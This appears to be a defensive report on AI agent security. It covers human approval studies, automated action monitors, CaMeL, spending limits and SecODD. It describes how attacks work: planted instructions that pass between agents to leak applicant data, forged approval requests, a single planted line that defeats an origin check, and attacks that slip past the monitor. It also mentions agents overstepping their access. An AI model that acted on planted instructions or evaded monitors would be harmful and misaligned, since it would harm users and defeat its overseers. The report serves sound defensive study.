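| How the participants controlled the agent | Share of the excess actions they stopped |
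|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 60% |
| A model passed routine actions and referred the rest to them | 54% |
| They wrote standing rules in advance | 40% |

In the middle group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of those requests. The standing rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Participants could choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the resulting requests. The few "never" rules blocked every excess action they covered.

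Some approvals were probably not mistakes, since a traveler may welcome $12 insurance they didn't request. Participants also had no real money or data at stake, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The experiment shows how readily people let an agent do more than they asked, which an attacker could exploit, but it does not measure how well they detect fraud.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests to run a command or change a file, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research company replace one request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Of these, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early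 in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that check. The testers were also not risking their own projects, so developers at work may be more careful.

Adding human review to the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5 percent. They refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check caught, so they did worse on the commands for which the company most needed human review.

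The automatic check is also a model, so an attacker can try to deceive it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to do this, and the check missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models with the check on. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, and only 0.09 percent succeeded with the check off, so this test reveals little about how much protection the check adds.

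### When review works

Reviewers need enough time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code with a fault the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They averaged 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the comparison overstates the effect of slower reading.

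In 34 of the 43 tasks the programmers failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore cannot find the doubtful cases just by asking reviewers whether they are sure. After seeing the agent fail visibly, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes programmers more alert only briefly.

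Reviewers also need information that the attacker did not supply. An employee who is checking a supplier's new bank account should call a phone number already on file, since the one in the email may belong to the attacker. The agent's summary is not enough, because it may repeat the attacker's claims. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, cites research in which attackers forged the approval request, so that the user saw one action and approved another. The payment system, which has the actual destination of the payment, should therefore generate the request.

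Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse. The payment has to wait while they check, and they must not lose a bonus or be reprimanded for refusing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should grant it. It also suggests monitoring whether people spend less time on each review while approving as often as before. A company can meet all these conditions for a few important decisions a day, but not for hundreds of commands.

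### Limits outside the model

The remaining safeguards do not depend on anyone noticing the deception. Ordinary software enforces them, so the agent cannot remove them, however persuasive the attacker's email is.

| Limit | How it works | What a deceived agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions restricted to the task | The agent gets only the data and tools its job requires | Misuse the tools it does need |
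| Short-lived credentials | Access expires after minutes or when the task ends | Do harm before then |
| Closed list of actions | Software rejects any action not on the list | Choose a listed action with the wrong target |
| Caps on amount and rate | Software counts what the agent spends or changes | Cause losses up to the cap |
| Checks on the origin of information | Certain actions require data from a verified source | Act on false data in that source |
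| Automatic stop | The agent halts at a limit or when its activity looks abnormal | Do harm before the stop |
| Rollback | Staff or software restore an earlier state | Send money or data that nobody can recall |

Restricting a model to a fixed list of actions helps most when every action on the list can do little harm, as with the acne creams in Utah's prescription pilot. A list that includes blocking an address offers less protection, because the address might belong to a payment provider.

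OpenAI advises companies to place each limit as close as possible to the effect it restricts. A payment limit, for example, belongs in the payment system, where it applies to every agent and every route to the money. In OpenAI's credential scheme, starting a task creates a token that records who requested the work and why. The agent exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived access to one resource. If PocketOS had issued its keys this way, the coding agent would probably have found nothing usable in that unrelated file. Stopping an agent and canceling its access are separate steps, because another program may still hold a valid token after the agent stops.

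The software also has to check permissions each time the agent acts. The agencies describe an agent that handles customer support tickets and receives permission only when it starts. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent can keep using that old permission, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Permitted actions can be harmful in combination. An agent's job may include both reading customer records and sending email, but doing one after the other can leak the records. Errico specifies a system that remembers what an agent has read and done. It always blocks certain forbidden actions, judges others in context and postpones those it cannot judge. Nobody has yet tested the specification in use. The system would still block the forbidden actions if the agent were deceived, but judging whether other actions fit the user's intent may require another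 model, which an attacker could also deceive.

Rollback is often incomplete. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that deleting part of an agent's conversation does not restore a file it changed or recall a message it sent. Saved copies of the whole machine can restore files. When an action cannot be undone, such as sending a message or a payment, the only safeguard that helps is to hold it in a queue until software has checked it. The record of approvals must also be kept where the agent cannot alter it, because a deceived agent might do so.

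### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

CaMeL is a design that prevents text the agent reads from adding steps to its work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain and test it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Applied to the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

1. A manager asks the agent to pay this month's invoices.
2. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts each amount and account number, and makes the payments.
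3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and returns the values the program asked for.
4. Other software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each action it applies the company's rules, such as never paying an account number taken from an email.

If an invoice contains an instruction to send the company's contracts to a stranger, the instruction never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step for sending contracts. This protection does not depend on recognizing the instruction, so better wording would not help the attacker.

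The design makes agents less useful because the planning model has to choose the agent's actions before any of the data is read. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The design hardly suits some jobs, such as doing whatever a customer requests by email, because the email has to influence which actions the agent takes.

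On a separate benchmark with planted instructions, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark was too easy to show what CaMeL adds for the best models.

The attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieved the records, and a coordinating agent had them summarized and included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. When the researchers passed data between agents through a separate channel, no attack on the benchmark succeeded. This change lowered task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

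CaMeL gives less protection against false evidence. If the program pays invoices that match an order and sets the rest aside, a convincing fake invoice can trigger the payment step. The new bank account in the supplier's email is a wrong value where the program expects an account number. The company can stop that payment with a rule about where account numbers may come from, but someone has to write that rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such rules.

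Tracking the origin of data can also stop an agent from finishing its work. Once an agent reads a stranger's email, a strict system may treat everything the agent writes afterward as untrusted and block its remaining actions. *APPA* (2026), a proposal whose corresponding author works at a software vendor, would let the agent inspect such material in a confined workspace. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents reduces the loss of usefulness. The origin labels also need protection. In an experiment cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, one planted line of text defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the software itself linked each piece of data to the request that fetched it.

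### A refund agent's maximum completed effect

A company finds an agent's maximum completed effect, a term from OpenAI's guide, by assuming that the agent is mistaken or deceived and working out how far it could get before another independent decision is required.

Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to *c* = $100 at a time without approval. The shop may think of $100 as its risk, but the limit applies to each refund separately. If the agent can issue *r* refunds an hour and nobody looks for *t* hours, the most it can pay out is

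*M* = *c* × *r* × *t*

If an attacker deceives the model into issuing a $100 refund every ten seconds, the loss between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday is $2,232,000. Requiring a person to approve refunds above $100 would not reduce this loss, because the attacker would ask for $100 or less each time.

| What the payment system enforces | Most the agent can pay out by Monday morning |
|---|---|
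| $100 per refund | $2,232,000 |
| Also $5,000 per calendar day, renewed at midnight | $20,000 |
| Also $5,000 in total until a person reopens the account | $5,000 |

Under the daily limit, an attacker can take $20,000 over the weekend, because it spans four calendar days, and can take $10,000 in about 17 minutes around midnight. The last row is the only one in which the total triggers a new decision. The payment system must add up refunds across all copies of the agent, since ten copies with separate totals could pay out $50,000.

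The decision to reopen the account must be independent. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but agents that read the same fabricated complaint may all believe it, as the debating analysts did in Wang and Saxena's trading experiment. A person who sees only the agent's explanation is hardly more independent. The shop's delivery records would be better evidence, unless the attacker can alter those too.

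Other rules make the fraud less attractive. If the payment system never refunds more than a customer paid, and sends the money only to the original card, the attacker needs 22,320 real purchases of $100 to reach the figure in the first row. A limit on total refunds has a drawback, because a malicious outsider can use it up and leave honest customers waiting until Monday. The shop can set the limit well above its ordinary refunds, but that raises the possible loss.

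If the agent can read every customer's address and send email, it could be tricked into leaking the whole customer list. That may be worse than losing money, and the refund limits do nothing to prevent it.

### SecODD and the conditions for automatic defense

A maker of self-driving cars declares the conditions in which its system may drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call this the *operational design domain*, or ODD. Kang and colleagues adapted the idea to automatic cyber defense in SecODD, published in October 2026. An organization declares in advance which combinations of four things it permits:

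ODD<sub>sec</sub> ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

Here *A* stands for the systems the defender may act on, *T* for the times when it may act, *D* for the sensitivity of the data involved and *P* for the permitted responses. In the example, the defender may isolate a single test machine during normal supervised hours, but it may not cancel every employee's credentials. During maintenance it may only propose actions.

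The defender is always in one of four states. It advises, takes reversible actions, takes high-impact actions that people authorized beforehand, or halts. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it goes back to giving advice. Kang and colleagues also turn human oversight into a quantity that an organization can estimate from its logs:

*P*<sub>int</sub> = Pr(a qualified person overrides the action within the time limit)

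An organization that claims to supervise its defender would have to show how often the person on duty had a real chance to step in. It would also have to rehearse its rollbacks, keep logs that the defender cannot rewrite, and provide two independent ways to halt the defender. If a rollback rehearsal fails, the defender loses its authority to act alone until the organization has retested it.

The evidence for SecODD consists of two invented scenarios that Kang and colleagues worked through on paper. In one, the defender mistakes the file migration for ransomware. In the other, clocks drift apart after maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes fail. The defender takes the failures for an attack and cancels credentials across the organization. SecODD classifies both responses as outside the permitted conditions and suggests milder ones, such as slowing down login attempts. The scenarios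 show that the scheme can sort failures and assign responsibility for them, but not that a security team using it would have fewer failures. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds still need calibration with data from real teams.

The comparison with cars breaks down in one important respect, because an intruder can deliberately fake the conditions that determine what the defender may do. Under SecODD, a severe ransomware warning and a recent attestation (a signed statement that a system is in its expected state) can together extend the defender's authority to production machines. An intruder who can rename files in bulk might trigger that warning on purpose, and the attestation could still be valid. A forged maintenance notice might stop the defender from acting. The fixed list of forbidden responses would still hold if the defender were deceived, but the parts of SecODD that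 change with circumstances need the same protection against false evidence as the defender itself.

### Three positions on what agents may do

| Position | What it permits | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| The six agencies, May 2026 | Agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks," with authority growing in stages | Security tools and standards for agents are immature |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Routine work within enforced limits, with an independent check before consequential actions | Limits can contain a deceived agent, and heavy restrictions push staff toward tools nobody controls |
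| Defenders who need machine speed | Immediate containment without waiting for a person | The intruder may finish before anyone reads the alert |

The positions overlap more than the table shows. The Australian Signals Directorate supports machine-speed defense in other guidance, provided people have approved the actions beforehand and can reverse them. OpenAI also limits automated incident response to containment that people have approved in advance, and has people handle ambiguous cases.

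Part of the disagreement is about what "low-risk" describes. The agencies would start from the task, while OpenAI asks how much harm remains possible once limits are in place. A refund agent has the riskier-sounding task, but if it can lose no more than $5,000, it may be safer than an email-reading assistant that can forward every message.

OpenAI's view is right only if the limits work as the company using the agent believes. PocketOS thought its key was only for managing web domains, and Cline's developers did not realize that their sorting agent could affect their releases. A company can test its limits by giving a deliberately hostile agent the same credentials and seeing what it can reach. There seem to be no published figures on how often such tests find a gap, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer because it sells agents.

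The value of human approval is also in dispute. If reviewers stop only one dangerous command in seven, as in Anthropic's experiment, making a defender wait for them delays the response for little benefit. The delay may be worthwhile if they scrutinize a few important requests as closely as users scrutinize plans. That experiment tested coding commands, so a similar one with security analysts and deliberately triggered alerts would be more relevant to automatic defense.

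The case for letting an automated defender act without approval depends on how often intruders do serious damage before a competent analyst could respond, and on how reliably teams can undo a mistaken block. Security teams could measure both from incident records and rehearsals. If most intruders need hours to do serious damage, a defender that acts in seconds has little advantage over one that waits ten minutes for approval. If many need only minutes, even a careful organization may have to accept some mistaken blocks, and would need to keep the defender away from anything that staff cannot quickly restore.
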